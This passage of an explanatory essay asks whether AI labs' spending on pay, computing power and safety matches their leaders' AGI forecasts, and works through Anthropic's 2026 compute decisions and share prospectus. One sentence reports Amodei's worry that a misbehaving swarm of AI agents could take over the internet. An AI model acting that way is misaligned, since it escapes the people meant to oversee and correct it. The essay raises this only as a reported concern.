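# Do AI labs' pay, capital spending and safety budgets match their stated AGI timelines?

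## How pay, spending, safety budgets and forecasts can be compared

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Several heads of AI companies have said publicly that AGI, or something close to it, will arrive within a few years. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. In January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that models would perform at the level of a Nobel laureate in several fields within one to two years. Most outsiders name later dates. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate was a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. By early 2026, forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus had moved their estimate to about 2033, for a less demanding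 standard. These figures come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the forecasting field for the research organization RAND.

AI company leaders' expectations about AGI ought to influence how their companies spend money. An outsider can therefore compare the date or range a leader gives in public with what the company spends on researchers' pay, computing power and safety. Safety spending here means spending on research and testing meant to keep AI systems under human control. From these three kinds of spending, one can try to infer a revealed belief, which is the expectation that would make the spending sensible. Economists infer what shoppers want from what they buy in much the same way, but the inference is harder with AI companies because their spending depends on many things besides when they expect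 AGI.

### Why a forecast costs little

A 2023 brief from CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University, describes how governments and companies use costly signals to make their intentions credible. It defines a costly signal as a statement or action whose sender would suffer a political, reputational or monetary loss by backing down. An AGI forecast barely meets this definition, because the speaker risks some reputation but only years later, and the term "AGI" is vague enough that a leader who misses the date can argue about what it meant.

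In the meantime, an early date can be useful. Investors pay more for a share in a company that may soon own AGI, ambitious researchers want to work where it will happen, and officials hurry when they think time is short. Sarma and colleagues observe that optimistic forecasts have these effects, which may in turn speed up development. They compare this to Moore's law, the observation that chips improve at a steady rate, which the chip industry turned into a shared plan. Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy.

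In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) calls AGI a case of "deep hype", meaning promises about a future so distant and vague that almost nobody can check them now, even as they attract investment and weaken the case for regulation. From a theoretical reading of leaders' statements, he makes a good case that such forecasts serve the people who make them. This reading can't establish whether those people believe their forecasts, because a sincere forecast raises money just as well as an insincere one.

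CSET sorts costly signals into four kinds, which apply by analogy to the conduct of AI companies. A leader who publicly names a date for AGI is tying their own hands, though only loosely. A finished data center is a sunk cost because the money is already spent. A twenty-year lease is an installment cost, which the company pays year by year. Chips that the owner can resell or rent out are a reducible cost. A purchase is weaker evidence of what the buyer expects when the buyer can more easily get out of it.

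### What each belief predicts

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, described a method for weighing rival explanations in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his 1999 handbook for intelligence analysts. The analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then judges for each cell how likely that evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Evidence that fits every hypothesis doesn't help the analyst choose between them, just as a fever shows a doctor that a patient is ill but does little to settle which illness it is.

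Heuer uses invented evidence to work through whether Iraq would retaliate for an American bombing in 1993. He gives no weight to Saddam Hussein's public statement, because Saddam might not do what he said. He does give weight to more frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents, because a government planning to retaliate would be more likely to make them.

A leader who says in public that AGI is about two years away may believe it, may privately expect AGI in about ten years, or may not believe the forecast at all and see AI as a valuable but ordinary technology. In the table, ≈ marks a cell that predicts much the same behavior as at least one other cell in its row.

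| Signal | Expects AGI in about two years | Expects AGI in about ten years | Does not believe the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public forecast | ≈ Names an early date | ≈ Names an early date if investors, recruits or officials respond to it | ≈ Names an early date for the same reasons |
| Researchers' pay: size | ≈ Very large offers | ≈ Very large offers if rivals want the same people | ≈ Very large offers if rivals want the same people |
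| Researchers' pay: timing | Most of the money within two years, for people who can help at once | ≈ Shares that employees earn over four years or more | ≈ Shares that employees earn over four years or more |
| Computing power: yearly amount | ≈ As much as lenders and suppliers allow | ≈ Fast growth while customers and rivals push for it | ≈ Fast growth while customers and rivals push for it |
| Computing power: delivery | Pays heavily for early delivery, ahead of any customer | Builds steadily, with much of the capacity due in the 2030s | Buys against signed customer contracts and keeps ways out |
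| Safety budget | A large share of staff and computing power now, if the leader thinks AGI dangerous | ≈ A modest program that grows over the years | ≈ Enough to satisfy customers, regulators and staff |

The row for the public forecast doesn't help separate the hypotheses, and neither do the two rows about size, which get the most news coverage. Timing separates them better, though not perfectly. A company may keep four-year vesting (the schedule on which employees earn their shares) out of habit, or because it wants people to stay after AGI arrives. A lease that runs to 2040 doesn't count against an early date either, because AGI would need many computers to run on.

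The safety row also depends on whether a lab's leader believes that AGI is dangerous and that money spent now can make it less so. A leader who believes neither can expect AGI in two years and still spend almost nothing on safety. But if a leader has publicly warned of both early AGI and catastrophe, the lack of a build-up in safety spending is evidence. Heuer tells analysts to note what is missing as well as what is present, because the steps an adversary has not taken before an attack may matter more than those it has.

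### How far one observation should move a belief

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports or counts against a hypothesis. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the updated odds, so a ratio of one leaves them unchanged.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 1, that a company's leader expects AGI in two years. The company then doubles its data-center budget. Suppose 90 percent of companies with such a leader would do this, and 80 percent of other companies would too, because their customers want more computing power. How much the observer should update depends on the ratio of these percentages, not on the number of dollars spent. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125, so the odds become 1.125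 to 1 and the observer's confidence rises from 50 percent to about 53 percent.

If the company had not raised its budget, the ratio would have been 0.1 ÷ 0.2, or one half, and confidence would have fallen to 33 percent. When nearly every company is raising its budget, a decision not to is more informative than a decision to do so, if the company could have spent more.

The ratios for weak signals can be multiplied together only if the signals are independent. Ten independent observations with a ratio of 1.125 each would multiply to odds of more than 3 to 1. But if five companies double their budgets because they are watching one another, their decisions amount to something closer to one observation than to five.

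### What else moves the money

First, rivalry can lead labs with different timelines to spend similar amounts. A leader who sees a one-in-ten chance of AGI arriving soon may match the spending of a competitor who is sure of it, because the consequences of losing the race would be so serious.

Supply and financing limit how much a company that expects AGI soon can spend. Chips and electricity are scarce, lenders can refuse, and a young company that buys computing capacity a year too early can go bankrupt, which is the risk Amodei has cited for Anthropic. Even the largest technology companies now rely on borrowing. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), they issued more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, while the cost of insuring their debt against default rose.

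Another factor is adoption lag, the time between AI being able to do a task and customers paying for it on a large scale. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely used, and when it affects the economy. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it, but ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right, and a company that predicts early AGI but modest sales isn't necessarily contradicting itself.

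Ordinary demand for cloud services is probably the largest confounder for some companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent computers to other businesses, and they would be building data centers even if nobody talked about AGI.

### How the money appears in accounts

Accountants record a computer differently depending on who owns it. Capital spending is money a company spends on long-lived assets it owns, such as data centers and chips. The company pays up front but spreads the expense over the years it expects to use the asset. If it buys $10 billion of chips and expects them to last five years, it reports $10 billion of capital spending in the first year and $2 billion of expense in each of the five years.

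A company that rents computing power may report no capital spending, only a running expense as it uses the machines. BIS uses the term "shadow borrowing" for a common arrangement in which a separate entity, backed by several investors, borrows money and builds the data center. The technology company takes a minority stake, signs a long lease and often adds guarantees. It then pays rent for many years instead of a large sum upfront, and most of the debt stays off its balance sheet.

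A tenant records a lease on its balance sheet only when the lease begins, and until then discloses it in the notes to its accounts. The credit-rating agency Moody's Ratings (2026) counted $969 billion of lease commitments at Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle at the end of 2025. Of that, $662 billion was for leases that had not yet begun, up from $231 billion a year earlier. These future leases are not current liabilities, so they are entirely off the companies' balance sheets (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Moody's flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center*). Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) compares them to a family's promise to rent a beach house for the next five summers. The family owes real money, but a bank will not treat the promise like a mortgage.

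Companies have some latitude in how they account for data centers. Bloomberg Tax's *AI Data Center Craze Demands Lease Accounting Judgment Calls* (2026) compares two payment firms that depend on them. PayPal included data centers among its leases, while Block recorded the cost of similar outside facilities as product development.

A compute commitment is a contract to buy or lease computing power in future years, and it is here that comparisons most often go wrong. Take Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In July 2026 Meta (2026) expected capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion for the year, a figure that includes principal payments on some of its leases. Its notes for the end of March, Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), list two far longer-dated sums:

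- $182.88 billion for leases that had not yet begun. They start at various times up to 2036 and run for as long as 30 years.
- $237.67 billion of other contracts that Meta cannot cancel, mostly for rented cloud capacity, servers, networks and data centers. Only $42.25 billion of this fell due in the rest of 2026 and $47.65 billion in 2027, which leaves about $148 billion for later years.

Adding Meta's capital spending to its commitments gives a misleading total of more than $550 billion, because it mixes one year's spending with payments that stretch over decades. It also counts some machines twice. A server that Meta had ordered by March and receives in the autumn is counted under commitments in March and under capital spending in the autumn. Only sums for the same year can be compared fairly. Rijo (2026), in *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*, put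 Meta's AI commitments at $454.52 billion by the autumn, and the same caution applies to that figure.

Some of this money is not firmly committed, and some is not for AI. Meta's non-cancelable contracts also cover consumer gadgets. Meta has separately agreed to buy up to $14.72 billion of cloud capacity over five years, but that obligation shrinks if the provider finds other customers. Industry-wide totals are even less precise. Axios reported a Morgan Stanley estimate of roughly $3 trillion in off-balance-sheet commitments at seven companies. The estimate has no clear time period, and the parties may renegotiate. Two of the seven companies are the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom. If a cloud company has committed to buying chips and the chipmaker has committed to buying the parts for them, the total probably counts some hardware twice.

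Stock-based compensation is pay in shares or options. A company records their value on the grant date as an expense, spread over the vesting period, so a $40 million grant that vests over four years becomes an expense of $10 million a year. No cash leaves the company, but existing shareholders end up owning a smaller part of it. If the share price triples, the employee's shares are worth three times as much, but the recorded expense doesn't change. Comparing a four-year package with another firm's annual salary sets a multi-year total against a one-year figure, the same mistake as with leases.

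Share grants are also weak evidence of what a lab's leaders believe. A leader who expected AGI in two years would think the company's shares were heavily undervalued and would be reluctant to give them away. But the company needs cash to buy chips, so that leader might grant shares anyway.

Labs usually spend less on pay than on computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that Anthropic's expenses for 2025 were $9.7 billion, including $6.8 billion, or 70 percent, for computing power. The rest covered staff and everything else. Epoch called these figures somewhat speculative because they rest on press reports of Anthropic's own projections. Firmer numbers are available for two Chinese developers, which had to publish their accounts before listing their shares. Staff costs, including stock pay, were about 15 percent of expenses at MiniMax in the first nine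 months of 2025 and about 23 percent at Z.ai in the first half. A lab can therefore make very large offers to a few researchers without giving up much computing power, so the offers are weaker evidence of conviction than their size suggests.

AI labs' accounts do not list safety spending separately. Accounting rules do not require it, and companies count the salaries and computer time that go into safety work as research and development. Outsiders have to rely on headcounts, pledges and whatever a company chooses to disclose.

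### Reading investment as a forecast

Under the heading "The Market Weight Signal", Sarma and colleagues treat large technology firms' investment as an implicit forecast. By their account, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were putting more than $300 billion a year into AI infrastructure because they expected transformative capabilities. They distinguish these firms from commentators because the firms are risking their own money. Spending in earlier AI booms was far smaller. Cyc, a knowledge base that the survey calls the most ambitious project of the 1980s wave, received roughly $500 million over a decade.

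The comparison with Cyc shows little beyond the size of the boom, because it sets one research project against a year's construction at four companies, three of which rent out what they build.

The survey raises three objections to its own argument. The firms that invest the most are often those that make the boldest forecasts, so the spending and the forecast dates reinforce each other but are not independent evidence. Firms may also spend because they fear a rival, even if their leaders do not privately believe that AGI is close. Finally, a handful of very rich companies may have few other attractive investments. Each of these factors makes it more likely that a leader who does not believe the forecast would still spend heavily, which moves the likelihood ratio closer to one.

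Even so, the survey rates capital investment "High" for robustness as a signal, and rates specific predicted dates "Low". The rating measures how consistent and independent a signal is, not how accurately it predicts a date. Consistent seems fair. Independent is hard to square with the survey's own worry about circularity. The survey also describes what investment shows as belief in near-term progress, which is a weaker thing than belief in AGI: a cloud company that expects nothing more than better programming tools next year has reason enough to build. (Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did most of the drafting, under the human authors' direction and checking, which is worth knowing in a study that weighs those companies' forecasts.)

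### The claim that believers would behave differently

Critics have also inferred from AI companies' conduct that the companies don't believe their stated timelines. In 2025 OpenAI released Sora, an app for making and watching short AI-generated videos. In *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that a company that still expected its technology to run large parts of the economy soon would not be seeking advertising money from fake videos of historical figures wrestling, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, would not be considering erotica for adult users. Newport concluded that OpenAI had spent tens of billions of dollars on what it hoped would be the most consequential invention in modern history, then found it impressive but not powerful enough to remake the world on its own. Others had made similar arguments about Alphabet's conduct in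 2023.

The pattern is common enough to have a name, which is also the title of an early 2026 essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, *If the Superintelligence were near fallacy*. Superintelligence here means AI far beyond human ability. The essay's examples include the claims that, if superintelligence were near, the researchers Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati would not have left OpenAI to found labs with less money, and Anthropic would not so tightly restrict where customers may use their subscriptions.

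The essay argues that a believer would do most of these things too. Ordinary products take only a few hundred engineers and are a hedge against progress stalling. Investors look at revenue, which lags well behind capability, so they will fund a promised cut of online shopping but not a promise of a hundred breakthrough drugs. A company that has promised them advertising must then deliver it. The labs also distrust one another and think they have to win, so they need the money. Participants in a separate LessWrong discussion, *Why is OpenAI releasing products like Sora and Atlas*, added that Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, could supply training data on how an AI acts in the world. Others there gave a simpler explanation, that progress was stalling.

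The reply is based on reasoning, not inside knowledge, and its writer admits that much of it lacks sources. It still defeats the strong form of Newport's claim, because if labs would launch a video app whether or not they expected AGI soon, the launch is not evidence of what they expect. The reply is weaker on cost, where the writer notes that a lab can pay the extra engineers in shares. That is cheap only if the lab doesn't expect the shares to be worth vastly more in two years. Video is also expensive to generate, and a company short of chips has to use some that could have gone to research. The amount of computing power and senior staff time OpenAI diverted to Sora would be far better evidence than the launch itself, but OpenAI has not had to publish either figure.

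## Why Anthropic did not buy more computing power in early 2026

Dario Amodei calls AGI "a country of geniuses in a data center", meaning millions of copies of an AI, each as capable as a Nobel Prize winner. By early 2026 he thought this might exist within one to two years, yet Anthropic was buying computing power more cautiously than its largest rivals. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him to explain the mismatch in *We are near the end of the exponential*, an interview published on February 13, 2026.

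Anthropic said in November 2025 that it would spend $50 billion on AI infrastructure in the United States. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, compared this with rivals' spending plans for 2026 alone: $200 billion at Amazon, up to $185 billion at Alphabet and as much as $135 billion at Meta. The comparison overstates the gap, because Anthropic also rents machines from Amazon and Google, whose budgets include the cost of building them. Still, Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some of its competitors.

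### The dates Amodei has given

Amodei described the country of geniuses in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. He recalled to Patel that he had expected it in "2026, maybe 2027", and called this a hunch that could be off by a year or two. Anthropic's March 2025 submission to the US government gave much the same dates. It defined powerful AI as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually, can use the software that people use for digital work, and can interact with the physical world.

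In January 2026, Amodei published a longer essay on the dangers of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Fortune (2026) wrote that the essay's two-year forecast might be his most explicit yet. He returned to the subject in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), and twice in the autumn, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

| When | Wording | Period it points to |
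|---|---|---|
| 2024 | "2026, maybe 2027" (his later recollection) | 2026 to 2027 |
| March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 (Anthropic) | Late 2026 to early 2027 |
| January 2026 | Within two years | By January 2028 |
| February 2026 | "one to two, maybe more like one to three" years, as a 50/50 hunch; 90 percent within ten years | Early 2027 to early 2029 |
| June 2026 | Likely if AI's scaling laws hold for "only a year or two longer" | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |
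| September 2026 | Slowing down might buy "an extra year or two" before critical capability | No date |
| November 2026 | AI is "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain" | No date |

Between 2024 and the middle of 2026, Amodei's expected date moved back by about a year. That is within the margin of error he had given, so it doesn't discredit the forecast. But it matters for spending, because he told Patel that being wrong by a year could bankrupt Anthropic.

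Amodei's autumn essays are harder to interpret. In September he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He worried that within six to twelve months a misbehaving swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. These statements seem to suggest that his forecast was moving earlier, but he gave no new date. He also asked the industry to slow down, and if it does, a late arrival will no longer be clear evidence that his forecast was wrong.

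Amodei gave 90 percent odds to a ten-year timeline, which he said was about as certain as anyone can be, but the two-year timeline was close to a coin toss. Patel's question is strongest if Amodei firmly expected the shorter timeline, and he never quite said that he did.

### Amodei's replies

Patel argued that anyone who expects a country of geniuses should want the biggest data center available, because its work would be worth trillions of dollars. Amodei first replied that AI spreads through the economy fast, "but not infinitely fast". Even if the technology arrived on time, revenue in the trillions might take another year or two or, less plausibly, five. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone, and health workers are still trying to eradicate polio with a vaccine that is decades old.

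His examples from Anthropic's own business are more relevant. Any programmer can easily set up Claude Code, the company's programming tool, but a large corporation still takes many months longer than a startup to adopt it, because lawyers and security staff have to approve it and executives have to justify the cost to the managers below them. His predictions had implied a lag before Patel questioned him. Fortune noted that in January he had predicted human-level AI within two years but the displacement of only half of entry-level knowledge workers within five.

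A data center takes one to two years to build or reserve, so in early 2026 Anthropic was choosing its capacity for 2027. Its revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from roughly $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025. Two more years at that rate would bring annual revenue to $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. To match that revenue, Amodei imagined ordering $1 trillion of computing power a year for five years, or $5 trillion in all.

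Amodei's main point was that buying too much computing power could ruin Anthropic. If it committed to spending $1 trillion a year and revenue then grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, revenue at the end of 2027 would be $250 billion, a quarter of the bill. If the last tenfold jump came a year late, revenue would be $100 billion, a tenth of the bill. He said that even $800 billion of revenue would mean bankruptcy, which seems too strong. A company that had grown eightyfold in two years could probably borrow to cover the shortfall, or sublet some of its machines. Larger shortfalls would be harder to cover, because a slump in demand would probably leave other AI companies with spare machines too, and few would want to rent more.

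Anthropic had therefore bought enough computing power to serve what Amodei called "pretty strong upside worlds", but not enough for tenfold growth. He thought selling to businesses made this safer, because they are steadier customers than consumers and bring better profit margins. He suspected that some competitors had never calculated their risks.

He also said that one reason Anthropic had not signed for $10 trillion of computing power starting in mid-2027 was that the world couldn't produce that much. The shortage is real, but it affects every buyer, so it does little to explain why Anthropic was more cautious than others, which was Patel's question.

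Finally, Patel suggested that a lab expecting AGI should use more of its computing power to build better models and put off making a profit. Amodei answered that research has diminishing returns. Each doubling of the computing power used for training improves a model by roughly the same amount. Suppose a lab spends $100 billion a year on computing, half of it on research. Raising the research share to 70 percent would take another $20 billion and make the research budget 1.4 times as large, which would give about half the improvement of a doubling. In Amodei's illustrative figures, $50 billion of computing power supports $150 billion of sales, so the same $20 billion could instead support $60 billion of sales.

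This reply fits badly with his later statements. If AI is now speeding up the development of better AI, as he wrote in September, extra research could yield more than the simple curve suggests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus Anthropic filed in October for its share sale, writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the core business plan depends on this feedback loop.

### His arithmetic for the industry

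Patel said that, on a timeline of one to three years, Anthropic should want $10 trillion of computing power by 2029 at the latest. Amodei replied that the industry as a whole was on course for roughly that much. He estimated that the data centers built in 2026 would draw 10 to 15 gigawatts of electricity, and he expected the figure to triple each year. He said each gigawatt costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year, so the total would reach "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029".

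| Year | Gigawatts added that year | Total added since the start of 2026 | Yearly cost of that total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10–15 | 10–15 | $0.1–0.2 trillion |
| 2027 | 30–45 | 40–60 | $0.4–0.9 trillion |
| 2028 | 90–135 | 130–195 | $1.3–2.9 trillion |
| 2029 | 270–405 | 400–600 | $4.0–9.0 trillion |

Amodei's calculations are correct. Counting only the gigawatts added in a given year lowers the cost range to $0.9 trillion to $2.0 trillion for 2028 and $2.7 trillion to $6.1 trillion for 2029, but his conclusion still holds for 2029. His assumption that annual construction triples each year is weak, because it requires 27-fold growth in three years and he offered it as mental arithmetic from a recent trend.

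On the table's figures, all the computing power the industry adds in 2026 and 2027 would cost at most about $0.9 trillion a year. Anthropic could therefore hardly have ordered $1 trillion a year for the end of 2027, as in his example of ruin. Its choice in February was between much smaller sums, where a mistake would have been easier to survive.

### Patel's rejoinders

Patel did not accept that customers' slow adoption of AI explains Anthropic's caution. Earlier in the interview he had called blaming slow adoption "cope", an excuse for models that can't yet do the job. He argued that employers pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages despite the trouble and risk of hiring people. An AI should be easier to take on, in his view, because it can read a company's files in minutes and an employer can copy one that has already proved itself.

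Patel then argued that the geniuses' value need not depend on existing customers. If a bank or a drug company refused to employ them, they could found their own companies, and if clinical trials delayed their medicines, they could do AI research in the meantime. He said he would happily buy $5 trillion of computing power to run an actual country of human geniuses, and wondered whether he and Amodei meant the same thing by "country of geniuses".

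Amodei asked in return whether $1 trillion of computing power a year would bring substantially more than $300 billion. Patel answered that it would if a competitor was buying the trillion. Amodei granted "some gain" but repeated that a company off by only a year would destroy itself.

Patel's objection is a reason to expect a shorter lag, but some lag would remain. A company founded by AIs would still need licenses, factories and buyers, while rent on the data center would be due from the first month. Still, the objection shows how modest Amodei's planning assumption was. He budgeted for an AI that would sell to corporations at the pace of a very successful software product, while writing essays about one that could cure most major diseases.

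Patel also guessed that if Anthropic's computing power kept tripling, it would have about 10 gigawatts by 2027 or 2028, costing $100 billion a year. Amodei wouldn't give figures but said that these were too small. 22V Research (2026), an investment-research firm, later used Anthropic's contracts to estimate that it had 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 and would have more than 30 by the end of the decade. Broadcom, which supplies chips, cited 5 gigawatts of demand from Anthropic in 2027 and 10 in 2028. Patel's guess therefore looks low, at least for late 2028. But Anthropic signed some of these deals after the interview, so they don't establish what it was planning in February.

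Anthropic had told investors that it expected to be profitable from 2028, and Patel asked why it would take profits in the year the AI geniuses might arrive. Amodei said that a lab's profit or loss depends heavily on forecasting errors, because it orders its machines before it knows the demand. If demand is higher than expected, the lab makes more money, but customers use machines meant for research. If demand is lower, the lab loses money and its researchers use the spare machines. Patel asked whether Anthropic was predicting a profit because it was systematically buying too little computing power. Amodei denied this and said that a lab that forecast demand perfectly would also make a profit.

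Patel's last objection bears most directly on revealed belief. He said he found Amodei's plan sensible only because he thought the country of geniuses was a long way off. The same plan would suit somebody who expected AI to generate trillions of dollars in about ten years. "That's just not my view," Amodei replied, and he predicted trillions in revenue before 2030. In his slowest plausible case, the geniuses arrive in 2028, when industry revenue is in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue reaches the trillions two years later. This prediction clearly differs from a ten-year view and can be checked in 2030, but it is another forecast, while Patel had asked about purchases.

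### A model of buying under the risk of bankruptcy

An invented example shows how much an observer can learn from a cautious purchase. Suppose each $1 of computing capacity earns $2 if customers use it and nothing if they don't. There is a 60% chance that customers will want $1 trillion of capacity and a 40% chance that they will want only $100 billion.

Let C be the amount the company buys, in billions of dollars, somewhere between 100 and 1,000. If demand is high, customers use all of it and the profit is 2C − C, or C. If demand is low, the company earns $200 billion from the $100 billion of capacity in use, and its profit is 200 − C. So:

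Expected profit = 0.6 × C + 0.4 × (200 − C) = 0.2 × C + 80

Every extra dollar of capacity adds 20 cents of expected profit, so a company that cares only about expected profit should buy the full $1 trillion. It would make $280 billion on average, but it would have a 40 percent chance of losing $800 billion.

Now suppose that the company can absorb a loss of only $130 billion. If demand is low, it loses C − 200, so C can be at most 330. Keeping C within this limit ensures that the company survives, but lowers its expected profit by $134 billion, to $146 billion.

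If the probability of high demand is p, expected profit is (2p − 1) × C + 200 × (1 − p), which rises with C only when p is above one half.

| Probability of high demand | Expected profit from buying $100 billion | From buying $330 billion | From buying $1 trillion | Best choice if the company can lose only $130 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | $100 billion | $54 billion | −$80 billion | $100 billion |
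| 0.55 | $100 billion | $123 billion | $190 billion | $330 billion |
| 0.60 | $100 billion | $146 billion | $280 billion | $330 billion |
| 0.95 | $100 billion | $307 billion | $910 billion | $330 billion |

An observer who sees the company buy $330 billion of computing power can infer that its leader gives high demand at least a 50 percent chance. But a leader who gives it a 55 percent chance would make the same purchase as one who gives it 95 percent. The purchase therefore doesn't help the observer tell the two apart (the likelihood ratio is one), though their regrets, which the accounts don't record, would differ.

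The cutoff of one half depends on the invented profit margin. In the figures Amodei gave Patel, $100 billion of computing power, half of it used for research, supports $150 billion of revenue. Each dollar spent on computing power then earns $1.50, which raises the cutoff to two thirds. Amodei's hunch was that the geniuses had a 50 percent chance of arriving within one to three years. The chance that they would arrive and that customers would promptly pay trillions must be lower still, unless weaker AI could earn as much. With those odds and margins, a company should turn down the largest order even if it has no fear of bankruptcy. This explains much of the apparent contradiction between Amodei's forecast and Anthropic's spending.

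The inference also depends on whether the company can get out of its contracts. If it could recover half the cost of unused capacity by subletting or cancelling, it could buy $560 billion and still lose no more than $130 billion. The cutoff would drop to one third, so the larger purchase would be weaker evidence of optimism. More cash also lets a company sign larger contracts without becoming more confident about AGI, and Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by October, according to Mowshowitz.

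Real demand could take more than two values. If ordinary growth in programming tools could fill $330 billion of capacity, buying that much would not be evidence about AGI. This is Patel's ten-year objection expressed in numbers, and Amodei doesn't answer it in his replies.

### What happened after February

Demand exceeded the plan within weeks. At Anthropic's developer conference in May, Amodei said that the company had prepared for tenfold growth a year and had seen eightyfold, VentureBeat reported. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, is misleading because eightyfold is an annualized rate, the growth a whole year would bring if every quarter matched the first. Revenue roughly tripled in the quarter, a pace that would multiply it by 81 over four quarters. Annualized revenue rose from around $10 billion to $30 billion, while the plan would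 have brought it to about $18 billion.

Amodei gave this as the reason for Anthropic's "difficulties with compute". Claude Code users complained about tighter usage limits, and some said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Three software bugs had also made the tool worse since early March, so a shortage of machines doesn't explain every complaint.

Anthropic then bought computing power quickly. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in April it signed with Google and Broadcom for five gigawatts, and soon afterward with Amazon for up to five more, promising to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over the next decade. In May it rented a data center in Memphis from SpaceX under agreements that either side can end with 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX prospectus quoted in Willison (2026). Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour usage limits for paying customers. *Anthropic swings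 to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's compute commitments totaled $895.4 billion by November.

By Amodei's account of lead times, Anthropic was short of machines in the spring of 2026 because it had not ordered them in 2024 or 2025. It was a far smaller company then, with revenue that only reached $1 billion in 2024, and few suppliers would have trusted it with a huge order. The decisions it made in February 2026 mostly concerned 2027, so the spring shortage does not show that Patel was right and Anthropic should have bought more that month.

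Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of what the shortage cost. The company had revenue of $4.8 billion in the first quarter and told investors to expect an operating profit of $559 million in the second, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a compilation of press reports. The actual profit was $974 million, which fits Amodei's theory that a lab makes money when it has underestimated demand. In the third quarter, however, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing power and made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion, Rijo reports. Amodei's theory links losses to overestimating demand, but Anthropic apparently lost money because it had underestimated demand and had to catch up.

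The $5 billion is an upper limit on what Anthropic overpaid, because it would have needed much of that capacity anyway and long-term contracts would also have cost money. That is a small price for protection against a possible loss in the hundreds of billions. The losses that don't appear in the accounts may be larger. Some customers left, and some research had to wait while paying users took the machines.

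Growth then slowed, as Nolan (2026) also reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. In the third quarter, revenue rose by fewer dollars than in the previous quarter for the first time, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Anthropic, First Read*. Mowshowitz mostly blames unpopular models and stronger competition from OpenAI, and expects growth to pick up again. A shortage of computing power could still have contributed if it held back the research behind those models.

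By his estimate, third-quarter revenue was 45 percent higher than second-quarter revenue. Another quarter of 45 percent growth would bring quarterly revenue to about $25 billion, or $99 billion a year, almost exactly what Amodei's tenfold curve gives for the end of 2026. Whether Anthropic ordered too little in February depends on how closely revenue follows that curve through 2027, when the capacity it was deciding on comes into use.

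## What Anthropic's share prospectus disclosed in autumn 2026

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first give the Securities and Exchange Commission a prospectus that describes its accounts, contracts and risks. Anthropic made its prospectus public on October 26, 2026. It amended the document on November 2 to add third-quarter results and on November 10 to update the information on its computing contracts. By November 17, Anthropic was offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

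Anthropic's shares were offered at $83 and closed 17 percent higher on November 19, their first day of trading (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). According to Anthropic (2026), the company received $91.6 billion from the public and another $26.0 billion from seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom.

Outside shareholders have little say in how Anthropic spends this money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. The seven founders jointly control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. Anthropic's spending is therefore somewhat better evidence of what its leaders believe than it would be if outside shareholders could overrule them.

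### Why the totals for computing power differ

Rijo reports that Anthropic left the total of its commitments blank in the October filing. Reporters added up the contracts themselves, and they counted different things.

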